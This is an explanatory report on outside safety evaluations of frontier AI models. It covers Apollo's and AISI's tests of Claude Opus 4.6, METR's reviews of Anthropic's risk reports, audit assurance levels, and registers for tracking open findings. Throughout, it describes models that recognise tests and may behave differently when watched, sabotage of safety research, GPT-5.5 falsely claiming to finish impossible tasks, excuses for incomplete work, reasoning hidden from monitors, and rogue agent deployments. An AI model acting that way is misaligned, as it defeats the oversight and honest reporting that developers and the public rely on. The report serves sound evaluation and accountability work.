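The reviewer judges both whether the claim is true and whether the developer's evidence supports it. If the reviewer gives only one verdict in the report, readers may take "the evidence is inadequate" to mean that the claim is false, or "we agree" to mean that the evidence was good.

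### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Apollo found no egregious misalignment (flagrant cases of the model acting against its developer's intentions) in preliminary tests, but that the model often mentioned that it might be in an evaluation.

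Apollo gave no formal assessment. It expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. Apollo also wrote in its summary that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. Without that statement, readers could have taken the absence of egregious misalignment as a passing result.

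A calculation shows how much less a clean result means when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10 per cent probability that a model is misaligned. A misaligned model would reveal its misalignment in 80 per cent of tests that it mistook for real use, but would behave well in any test it recognised. An aligned model always behaves well.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
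|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 75% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the evaluator has learned nothing. Bad behaviour would have been informative, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test probably behaves no better when it doesn't. Apollo's tests could therefore have revealed misbehaviour, but good results could not provide much reassurance.

Anthropic reported that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results", published a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed, and said it was still interested in outside testing. It did not say how long Apollo could have continued. The model was released less than two weeks after Apollo first got access, since Anthropic was already correcting the published system card on 6 February.

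### Was the gap treated as a footnote?

Some readers objected that Anthropic had treated the missing assessment as a minor detail. The assessment has its own heading in the system card, which is more than 200 pages long, but the abstract calls the model "well-aligned" without mentioning that a specialist evaluator had declined to give a view.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took Apollo's statement to mean that Apollo had too little time. He worried that Anthropic might be interested only in outside tests that take about three days. Apollo's summary does not mention a request for more time, so it is unclear whether Anthropic refused an extension or Apollo chose not to begin a longer project.

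Anthropic investigated the underlying problem by suppressing parts of Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity associated with being tested, then repeating some of the behavioural tests. A participant in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread about Apollo's decision, quotes the main result: one version of the method moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a rate above the ordinary rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic concluded that if Opus 4.6 were much less suspicious of being tested, it would behave only slightly worse than it did in the original tests.

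This is useful evidence, but it comes from the developer and does not replace an outside assessment. Another participant pointed out that Anthropic had not repeated all its alignment tests in this way. The participant who quoted the result guessed that Apollo lacked the access to the model's internals that the method requires. If so, Apollo could not have repeated Anthropic's experiment with the same access, even if it had more time.

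Mowshowitz also quotes two views on what Apollo's decision implies. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said it was becoming harder to distinguish a genuinely aligned model from one responding to the test. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind thought the likelier explanation was that test set-ups share features that models easily recognise. These views are compatible, and if Krier is right, more realistic tests would help.

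The forum thread also contains a defence of Anthropic. Apollo had not taken part in the alignment assessment of Opus 4.5, so readers had no earlier result from Apollo to compare with its statement. Many readers may have concluded that Anthropic's models were becoming more suspicious of tests, although by Anthropic's own measure Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 did.

### A qualified conclusion after three days

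The UK's AISI did compare the models, and Anthropic published the results in the same system card. Over three working days, AISI tested whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research while working as an assistant inside an AI company, and how well it recognised that it was being tested.

| AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
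| Picked out the evaluation from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluations less often than the older models but was better at recognising them when asked. An evaluator who counted only the mentions would have thought evaluation awareness was declining.

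AISI found no research sabotage in its tasks. It warned that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident it would not be caught, and that the model's ability to recognise tests made the result harder to interpret. AISI also tested only a limited number of scenarios and one route to harm.

Both evaluators had doubts about how the model behaved under test, but AISI published a qualified conclusion and Apollo withheld one, probably in part because AISI was answering a narrower question. "We found no sabotage in these tasks" is true even if the model recognised every task as a test, whereas a judgement about the model's alignment depends on how it behaves elsewhere. AISI also had tests ready. Mowshowitz fairly objected that three days are enough only for limited automated tests, but AISI had done much of the work beforehand, when it designed them.

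### "Initial evidence" about Opus 4.5 Preview

AISI described that preparation in April 2026 in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports tests of four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 called Opus 4.5 Preview. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Its tasks included preparing data to train another model out of self-preservation and choosing a system to monitor a model's behaviour. Every task gave it ways to do deliberately poor work.

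The team varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the assistant was helping to change itself or another model, and whether it worked alone or with a user. A separate AI model played the user and simulated the results of the assistant's actions. An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and judged all of those to be false alarms, mostly because the assistant had given reasonable grounds for a poorer choice. The team could not rule out sabotage in such cases but thought it more likely that the assistant had misunderstood the task.

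From this, Souly and colleagues claim only "initial evidence" that Opus 4.5 Preview lacks tendencies that would contribute to sabotage of safety research. They state four limits:

- The model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice, or in response to a trigger they did not test.
- They tried a limited set of research aims and activities.
- The model could often recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests.
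- They did not test other routes to harm, such as inserting flaws into code or corrupting training data.

To measure test recognition, the evaluators asked the models to distinguish simulated conversations from records of AISI staff using a coding assistant. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62 per cent of the time. The models found the sabotage scenarios easier to identify, often because the work was unusually sensitive and the stakes were high.

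A better simulation would not remove that clue, because AISI specifically wants to test sensitive work. Souly and colleagues argue that if real tasks were equally sensitive, a model would become suspicious during those too, and the tests would still represent its behaviour reasonably well. This is a reason not to discard every result from a suspicious model. But it holds only if real and simulated tasks look alike to the model, and companies probably do not yet give models many real tasks of this kind.

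The later Opus 4.6 result had almost the same limitations. AISI said it was working on them.

### The survey behind Anthropic's R&D conclusion

When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it had to judge the case for a conclusion Anthropic had already reached. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

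The capability threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the automated tests for them to rule this out. On one set of research tasks, it scored 0.6124. Anthropic would have been confident that the model had not reached the threshold if it had scored below 0.6. In another test, the model used experimental supporting software and made a program run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours.

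Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether, within three months and with better supporting software and tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 of 16.

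METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR said the accurate result was 15 negative answers after follow-up and one person who had not directly answered.

The miscount makes the report less accurate, but correcting it would barely change the strength of the case. METR found other problems with the survey and graded them by how much uncertainty they introduced.

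| Problem | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 per cent | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work, as METR had seen in its own productivity trials | Significant |
| The title and wording presented the survey as a way to rule the threshold out | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk | Minor |
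| Only 16 people took part | Minor |

If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 per cent, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely", which would be a poor basis for calling a risk very low. In the earlier example of precaution, safeguards were justified at any probability above 1 per cent, but an answer of "unlikely" in this survey could mean 1 per cent or 49. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting staff enter any percentage. Mowshowitz similarly objected that a developer has to rule out the threshold, not merely consider it unlikely.

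METR also saw two gaps in the argument, neither of which a better survey would fill. First, AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without explaining why automation would reach AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument.

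### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate R&D in key fields, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. Anthropic also gave METR further information privately, which helped but was not enough by itself.

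METR graded the steps of the argument separately, so readers can see where it departed from Anthropic's reasoning. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating R&D, but was uncertain whether this was enough to make the risk low. It still agreed with the final conclusion about catastrophe.

The later evidence helps show that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but it cannot show that the company had good grounds in February. A decision to release a model cannot rest on months of public use that come afterward, and if Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, those months might have revealed it through actual harm. METR's agreement also covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. It explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could not apply the conclusion to that model.

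In the system card, Anthropic had acknowledged much of the uncertainty, calling its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and describing a "gray zone" in which the distance to the threshold was unclear. As a precaution, it wrote a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) separately reviewed two versions of the report. Anthropic's policy requires this kind of argument for models at AI R&D-4, so the decision resembled a provisional rating, although Anthropic maintained that the model was below the threshold.

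### Why METR published two versions

METR began its official review of the R&D section on 6 March 2026. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. The original assesses Anthropic's report as it stood that day. The updated version assesses the report as METR expected it to read after Anthropic's corrections, and omits two criticisms:

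- Anthropic counted the missing answer as negative, which METR had graded as a significant issue.
- Anthropic left out the word "modest". The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, so leaving out the word slightly overstated what staff had ruled out. METR had graded this as a minor issue.

The updated version therefore reports no problem with how Anthropic presented the available evidence. The criticisms of the survey's design and of the wider argument remain. METR also still judges that the evidence was inadequate, since changing how Anthropic described the survey could not make the answers more informative.

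METR (2026) recommends reading the original review and promises another update if Anthropic's changes materially affect its opinion. Publishing both versions lets a company correct its mistakes without hiding that it made them. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would not have learned from its main findings that Anthropic had miscounted an answer. But the updated review also credits Anthropic for corrections it had not yet published, so readers have to check whether Anthropic went on to publish them.

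Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication and a right to remove sensitive information, though METR reports that it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic's decision to let a critical review appear counts in its favour, but when a company can veto publication, outsiders cannot assume that the published reviews represent all those it receives.

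### What a time-bounded audit can claim

Readers also need to know how much work supports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out AVERI's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. A level describes how confident auditors are in their findings, not how safe the company is, so auditors could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

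| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Abilities that need sophisticated testing, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems, company records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
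| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware and premises | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. As of January 2026, they did not consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

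An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The paper's example of a suitable conclusion is that auditors found no evidence, in three weeks of testing through queries, that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This states the duration, the kind of access and the ability tested. A broader claim that the system "cannot help with cyberattacks" would need evidence that such an audit does not collect.

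Part of the AAL scale comes from other industries, where auditors and reviewers give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, reasonable being the stronger. At AAL-1, auditors have found no glaring problem in what they examined, but they take the company's statements largely at face value. The paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

METR's R&D review seems closest to AAL-1. It took weeks, covered one model and those less capable, and relied on Anthropic's summaries of its conversations with the five staff members. But METR also used evaluations it had carried out for other purposes, so its conclusion had a stronger basis than the level of the review alone would suggest. Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 does not fit naturally on the scale, because the levels grade confidence in a conclusion and Apollo did not give one.

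Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding is valid and to treat it as expired when those conditions no longer hold. They expect AAL-1 conclusions to become outdated quickly. METR's review has such a condition. It does not extend to models more capable than Opus 4.6, so someone has to arrange a new review for each such model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the authority to request a review for the August 2026 Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

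## How open findings are tracked, retested and closed

A published review is not updated as the system it covers changes. Engineers repair faults, the developer releases new versions, and customers use them in ways nobody tested. Someone has to track the open findings through these changes. One way is to keep a register with an entry for each finding, which the developer and the evaluator update until they have grounds to close the finding.

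### From open to closed

Once the evaluation ends, an open finding ideally goes through four steps:

1. The developer gives it to a named person and sets a date for the repair.
2. Engineers make the repair, or the developer records why it has decided against one.
3. An evaluator does a retest on the version that the developer has released or will release.
4. The evaluator closes the finding, downgrades it or carries it forward.

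Closing a finding means recording that the retest met a standard both sides set beforehand. Downgrading lowers a finding's severity but leaves it open, perhaps because the repair works in most cases. A finding that the evaluator carries forward keeps its grade and gets a date for the next test. Every entry, including a closed one, also needs to name an event, such as a major change to the model, that would require another test.

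"Repaired" has to be a separate status from "closed". A repair may not work, may cover only the examples in the evaluator's report, or may stop working after a later change. If a register uses one status for both, readers can't tell a tested repair from an untested one.

Evaluators can close some findings without a repair. In the earlier example of the network exercises, they can close the finding if the logs show that nobody left a file of answers in the test environment. Withdrawing a model also ends the immediate problem, but its successor may have the same fault, so evaluators should test it before closing the finding.

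### One invented entry

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system misses one class of harmful actions by AI agents. On the last day of the evaluation, the two sides agree how they will judge the repair. The evaluator will stage 300 new actions of the same kind and calculate the 95 per cent upper bound on the share that the monitor misses. If the bound is below 1 per cent, the finding closes. If it is between 1 and 5 per cent, the finding's severity falls to moderate, and if it is above 5 per cent, the severity is high. They also agree to test again whenever the agents get a new tool.

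| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | The monitor misses 18 of 60 staged actions | Open, high severity |
| 13 March | The developer makes its head of monitoring responsible, with a repair due by 27 March | Assigned |
| 20 March | Engineers change the monitor | Repaired, not verified |
| 8 April | The monitor in use misses 2 of 300 new actions (upper bound 2.1%) | Downgraded to moderate, next test due 8 July |
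| 2 June | The developer gives its agents a new tool | Test brought forward |
| 9 June | The monitor misses 12 of 300 (upper bound 6.4%) | High severity again |
| 30 June | After a second repair, the monitor misses none of 300 (upper bound just under 1%) | Closed until the next trigger |

The engineers may have believed on 20 March that they had solved the problem, but the April test showed that they had only mostly solved it. If the evaluator had only repeated the original 60 actions and the monitor had caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would still have been about 5 per cent. Even that figure would have been too optimistic, because the engineers had seen those actions and could have designed the repair around them.

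In June, the agreed trigger brought the next test forward by five weeks, although nobody had noticed a new fault.

The register also has to include the tests that went badly, so that readers are not misled by a selected result. Suppose the monitor misses 1 per cent of actions. A single test of 300 actions then has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no misses. If the developer runs ten such tests and reports only the best one, the chance that the reported test shows no misses rises to about 40 per cent.

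### What GPT-5.5's system card records

The system cards and reviews that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR publish contain parts of a register of open findings, but they do not list an owner, a date and a status for each one. The companies may keep fuller registers internally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, shows that findings about one model can be in very different states at release.

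| Finding | Who tested | State at release |
|---|---|---|
| A way past the cyber safeguards | AISI | OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version |
| Other serious failures of the cyber safeguards | External red-teamers | The final version blocked all that testers had verified |
| Serious failures of the biological safeguards | Expert red-teamers | The final version blocked all that testers had verified |
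| Biology results from earlier checkpoints | SecureBio | SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model |
| False claims to have finished an impossible programming task | Apollo Research | Reported, with no repair or retest |

As described earlier, a configuration problem in the version that OpenAI supplied prevented the final check on AISI's finding. In the invented register, this finding would have stopped at "repaired, not verified".

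Directly after describing AISI's work in the system card, OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all verified high-severity failures "from these campaigns". A quick reader could miss that this phrase refers to a separate set of external red-teaming campaigns. OpenAI does not extend the claim to what AISI found.

The missing check might not have taken long, because AISI already had its attack method and only had to try it on the correct version. If the attack had failed, AISI could have closed the question of whether OpenAI had stopped it. But AISI would have had to search again to learn whether a modified attack would succeed.

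SecureBio's entry is open because the released model differed slightly from both of the checkpoints SecureBio tested between 2 and 9 April. SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the released model and report any differences "as needed". The finding was carried forward with a sensible task but no date, so nobody outside can tell when the work is overdue.

OpenAI gave no date for following up Apollo's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. It promised to investigate an apparent rise in fabricated facts, which it thought might be a false alarm caused by the way it removes personal details from conversations, but again gave no date. OpenAI did update the model's system card one day after publication to describe safeguards for customers who build on the model, so a system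 card can record later news.

Even an ordinary test result needs a date and a version so that readers can track it. According to the system card, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Later counts were 2 and 3, and without a record connecting the three figures, readers can't tell whether each replaces the previous one.

### Looking for a later retest

For GPT-5.6, fixes dealt with the safeguard failures that testers had reported, but similar failures were still expected. A register would need separate entries for the reported failures and the wider weakness. The first can close after a clean retest, but the second has to stay open because stopping known attacks is little evidence that the safeguards will stop the next variation. Otherwise, the closed entries could make the safeguards look stronger than anyone believes they are.

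No published test appears to have settled AISI's question about GPT-5.5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports pre-release tests of a later OpenAI model. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. That was a good way to study the model's behaviour, but it cannot show whether OpenAI repaired the classifiers.

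Further tests may be harder to arrange. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. Kelly writes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

A retest needs the developer's cooperation but not, strictly, early access, since the version that matters is already on sale. OpenAI may suspend or ban accounts that appear to be misusing its models for cyberattacks, and an evaluator who repeats an attack from an ordinary account would look much like an attacker. The evaluator also needs to know which version of the safeguards is running, which a customer normally can't see.

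### A repair within a day at Anthropic

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was a bug that left some agent activity unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

Working inside the company probably helped. METR noted that some of the vulnerabilities would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator on site can also explain a problem directly to the people who maintain the system. If engineers fix a bug early in a three-week stay, the evaluator may still be there to retest it.

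The speed of the repair reduced the time the gap was open, but it is not evidence that the repair worked or still works. Anthropic and METR arranged the stay as a single engagement, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. Internal monitoring changes often, so a repair that passed testing in March could fail after an update in May without anyone outside the company knowing.

METR's Frontier Risk Report includes findings from this work. The report assessed whether AI agents inside the four participating companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very hard for the companies to find and stop.

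METR expected this conclusion to become outdated quickly. It thought such deployments would plausibly become much harder to stop within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Because the exercise assesses companies instead of single models, METR can repeat it on a schedule without waiting for a model release, which makes it suitable for tracking a weakness from one edition to the next.

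The terms of METR's first edition make it hard for the public to track findings from one edition to the next. Each company could redact or anonymise its non-public information, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. If METR reports in the next edition that an unnamed company has a gap in its monitoring, readers may be unable to tell whether the gap is old or new.

A company could also leave the exercise without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. All four companies stayed in the first edition. If one dropped out of a second, readers would notice its absence but would not learn why it left or what had happened to the weaknesses found earlier.

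The companies had no right to approve this report, so METR had more freedom over it than over many earlier ones. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. A complete register would still need to list these claims, with a low confidence grade, so that someone could check them later.

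### How METR's objections closed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are the best public record of findings over time. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers Opus 4.6 and has two versions, one for Anthropic's draft of 11 February 2026 and one for its revision of 3 March.

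METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three. It also listed its objections, graded each as minor, significant or critical, and rated none critical.

| Review | Objections removed | Objections that remained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An earlier draft had 6 significant and 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| March 2026 | 2 significant, 6 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |

The 2025 figures do not show exactly how many objections Anthropic resolved, because some of those in the final review were new. The March review is more useful because METR lists each objection it removed in an appendix, with its grade and the reasoning behind it. This list is the closest thing in these documents to a public register, although it does not include owners or retest dates.

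One of the removed objections concerned a central claim, that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour. In February, METR objected that such goals could also arise at other stages. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed the objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim.

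Removing an objection did not always mean that the underlying behaviour had changed. METR had noticed that Opus 4.6 often made excuses for incomplete work, such as calling a problem "expected". In February, METR cited this behaviour to dispute a statement in Anthropic's report about whether the model tried to hide what it was doing. By March, METR had removed this objection, but it still listed the excuses as clearly misaligned behaviour. If a register had tracked the objection and the behaviour as a single entry, closing the entry would have hidden the unsolved problem with the model.

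Other objections were resolved in private. METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and it withdrew its objection after Anthropic explained the cause in correspondence. Readers can't see the explanation that satisfied METR. In another case, Anthropic confirmed privately that the model had scored poorly on a test, then added information to its public report, and METR deleted the entry altogether. Resolving an objection this way is better because other people can check it.

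METR also had an objection that it wanted more information about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. After Anthropic shared results from an automated scan of the tasks and from human review, METR downgraded the objection from significant to minor. It kept the objection open partly because the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks. Anthropic's staff had made a basic check of these and found nothing more worrying than in the rest.

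A register of findings needs links between entries as well as a status for each, because an answer that settles one doubt can raise another. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

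### How METR's recommendations fared

METR ended each review with recommendations. The February and March 2026 lists are the same, which is not surprising. Anthropic could revise its report in three weeks, but most of the recommendations called for new experiments or changes to its working practices. Comparing those lists with the October 2025 list is more informative.

| Recommendation in October 2025 | In February and March 2026 |
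|---|---|
| Find ways to set an upper limit on what more capable models can do | Repeated: use more rigorous tests than a survey of 16 staff |
| Test monitoring on known incidents or on models made to misbehave | Broadened: attack the monitoring and other review processes |
| Test whether models can tell evaluations from real use | Repeated: study how this affects the results |
| Test whether models can sabotage work without monitors noticing | Changed: train models to hide harmful reasoning, to see how well they can |
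| Collect incidents and share them with reviewers | Changed: study how staff use AI and how often warning signs occur |
| Avoid unnecessary training pressure on models' reasoning | Not listed |
| Predict models' performance in advance | Not listed, though METR still criticised a lack of testable predictions |
| Consider removing discussions of scheming from the training data | Not listed |

The 2026 reviews also contained new recommendations. METR wanted Anthropic to monitor closer to 100 per cent of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent, up from about 10 per cent. It suggested using several different AI models for important checks, in case one model misses a problem or helps another to conceal it. It also asked Anthropic to reserve some alignment tests and never use them to improve a model, so that good results on those tests would be less likely to reflect narrow fixes.

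A recommendation may disappear from the list because the developer adopted it, the evaluator changed its mind, or other matters became more urgent. METR does not give the reason for each one. The 2026 reviews, for example, do not show whether Anthropic tried removing discussions of scheming from its data, rejected the idea, or never considered it.

Monitors can read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises the model for writing such things down, it may learn to conceal them. In 2025, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of this training pressure on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible.

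Anthropic revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in another model's system card. METR called the steps Anthropic suggested for future models "promising". This probably explains why the recommendation was not on the next list, although a suggested step is weaker evidence than a completed one.

The episode also shows the danger of closing a question based only on the developer's answer. Anthropic's first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and it was discovered only because METR asked again. METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

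During its three-week stay at Anthropic, METR also attacked the company's monitoring, which fulfilled part of the review's advice. But a member of Anthropic's staff initiated the stay, and METR does not link it to the review. Anthropic may have been responding to the recommendation, or it may have wanted the work done anyway.

The recommendation on the survey clearly remained open. METR asked for something more rigorous in February and March, and in April it was still criticising the same survey in its review of Anthropic's case on automated research. It is less clear whether the recommendation on tests that models recognise remained open. Anthropic had already repeated some of its tests while suppressing the model's suspicion that it was being tested, but METR still wanted a deeper study.

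### Public responses and continuing access

It takes a close comparison of three long documents to work out what became of METR's recommendations, and some of the answers are still missing. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose a system that would make this much easier. At least every quarter, evaluators would publish a report that includes the recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would publish a separate response with:

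- the recommendations it intends to adopt
- a plan and timetable for adopting them
- its reasons for declining any others

It would then report on its progress periodically. The authors also suggest that the response could name who is responsible for each action.

Together, the two documents would provide much of what a public register would. If a developer promised a repair by June and the evaluator still listed the problem in September, anyone could see the delay. The developer could still refuse a recommendation, but it would have to explain why.

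Publishing open findings is risky because a detailed description of an unrepaired weakness could help someone exploit it. Besides the redactions described earlier, the paper suggests that evaluators could recommend a repair period and then assess the result. For the most sensitive weaknesses, the public list might have to include only the fact that a certain system has a serious problem and the date the repair is due.

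A timetable also does not show whether a repair works. This is a large part of the authors' case for continuous access. Resident evaluators can retest repairs, while evaluators who leave after each review may not learn until they return that a developer has failed to act.

Where continuous access is not yet possible, the authors recommend regular reviews with extra ones after certain events. These could include:

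- a major increase in a model's capabilities
- access to new tools or more computing
- changes to monitoring or to what agents may do
- a serious incident
- evidence that a safeguard has failed

Many of these events are visible only inside the company, so the evaluator would depend on the developer to report them. Unannounced checks could help, because a developer that knows the date of a review has time to prepare for it. But they are harder to organise, since the evaluators need security clearance, equipment and staff to talk to, and developers may be less willing to agree to them.

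The proposal is voluntary, although parts of it resemble American law. The authors point out that quarterly reports would match the default schedule in California's SB 53 for reporting assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of AI. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules on managing such risks. Both quarterly reporting and annual audits differ from tracking each finding until an evaluator has retested it.

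### Updates and incident reports under the EU Code

Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that the safety rules cover. The report must explain why the company considers the model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Like triggers in a register, these conditions show when a conclusion should be reopened.

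A company that cannot finish the report by release may send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The interim version must already contain the company's reasons for going ahead, so the company must still make its decision about risk by release.

Signatories must update a report when they have reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined their reasoning. Examples include a material change in the model's abilities and a serious incident. If a signatory is itself making a change to the model that requires an updated report, it must finish the report before releasing the change. Signatories must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

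Serious incidents have a faster schedule. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The company must then send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it.

Most open findings would not qualify for this schedule, because nobody suffers serious harm when a tester gets past a model's safeguards in a controlled evaluation. A finding like AISI's on GPT-5.5 would probably fall under the slower rules for updating a model report, and only if it seriously undermined the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The update would go to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of their model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public might not learn whether anyone had retested the safeguards.

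## Who decides and who bears the risk while a finding is open

A finding can stay open for months, and in the meantime the risk owner has to decide whether to release the system or keep using it. The risk owner is the named person or body that accepts, reduces or refuses residual risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards, including the risk from open findings. If the risk owner decides wrongly, other people may suffer most of the harm.

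### Authority, liability and exposure

"Carrying the risk" of an open finding can mean having the authority to release the system, being legally liable if it causes harm or breaks a rule, or being exposed to the harm itself. The table separates these three meanings for the invented coding assistant, assuming its developer releases it before anyone knows how often it hides failed tests.

| | Authority to release | Legal liability | Exposure to harm |
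|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Makes the decision | The likeliest target of a lawsuit or a regulator | Lost customers, and damage to its own systems |
| Outside evaluator | None, but may be able to publish its doubts | Possible claims over how it tested or what it reported | Mostly to its reputation |
| Government | Usually none beforehand, but may have powers afterwards | Rarely liable for a company's product | Public services that use the assistant |
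| Customers | Decide only whether to use it | May have to compensate their own users | Faulty software and lost data |
| Third parties | None | Usually none | Can suffer harm without having used it |

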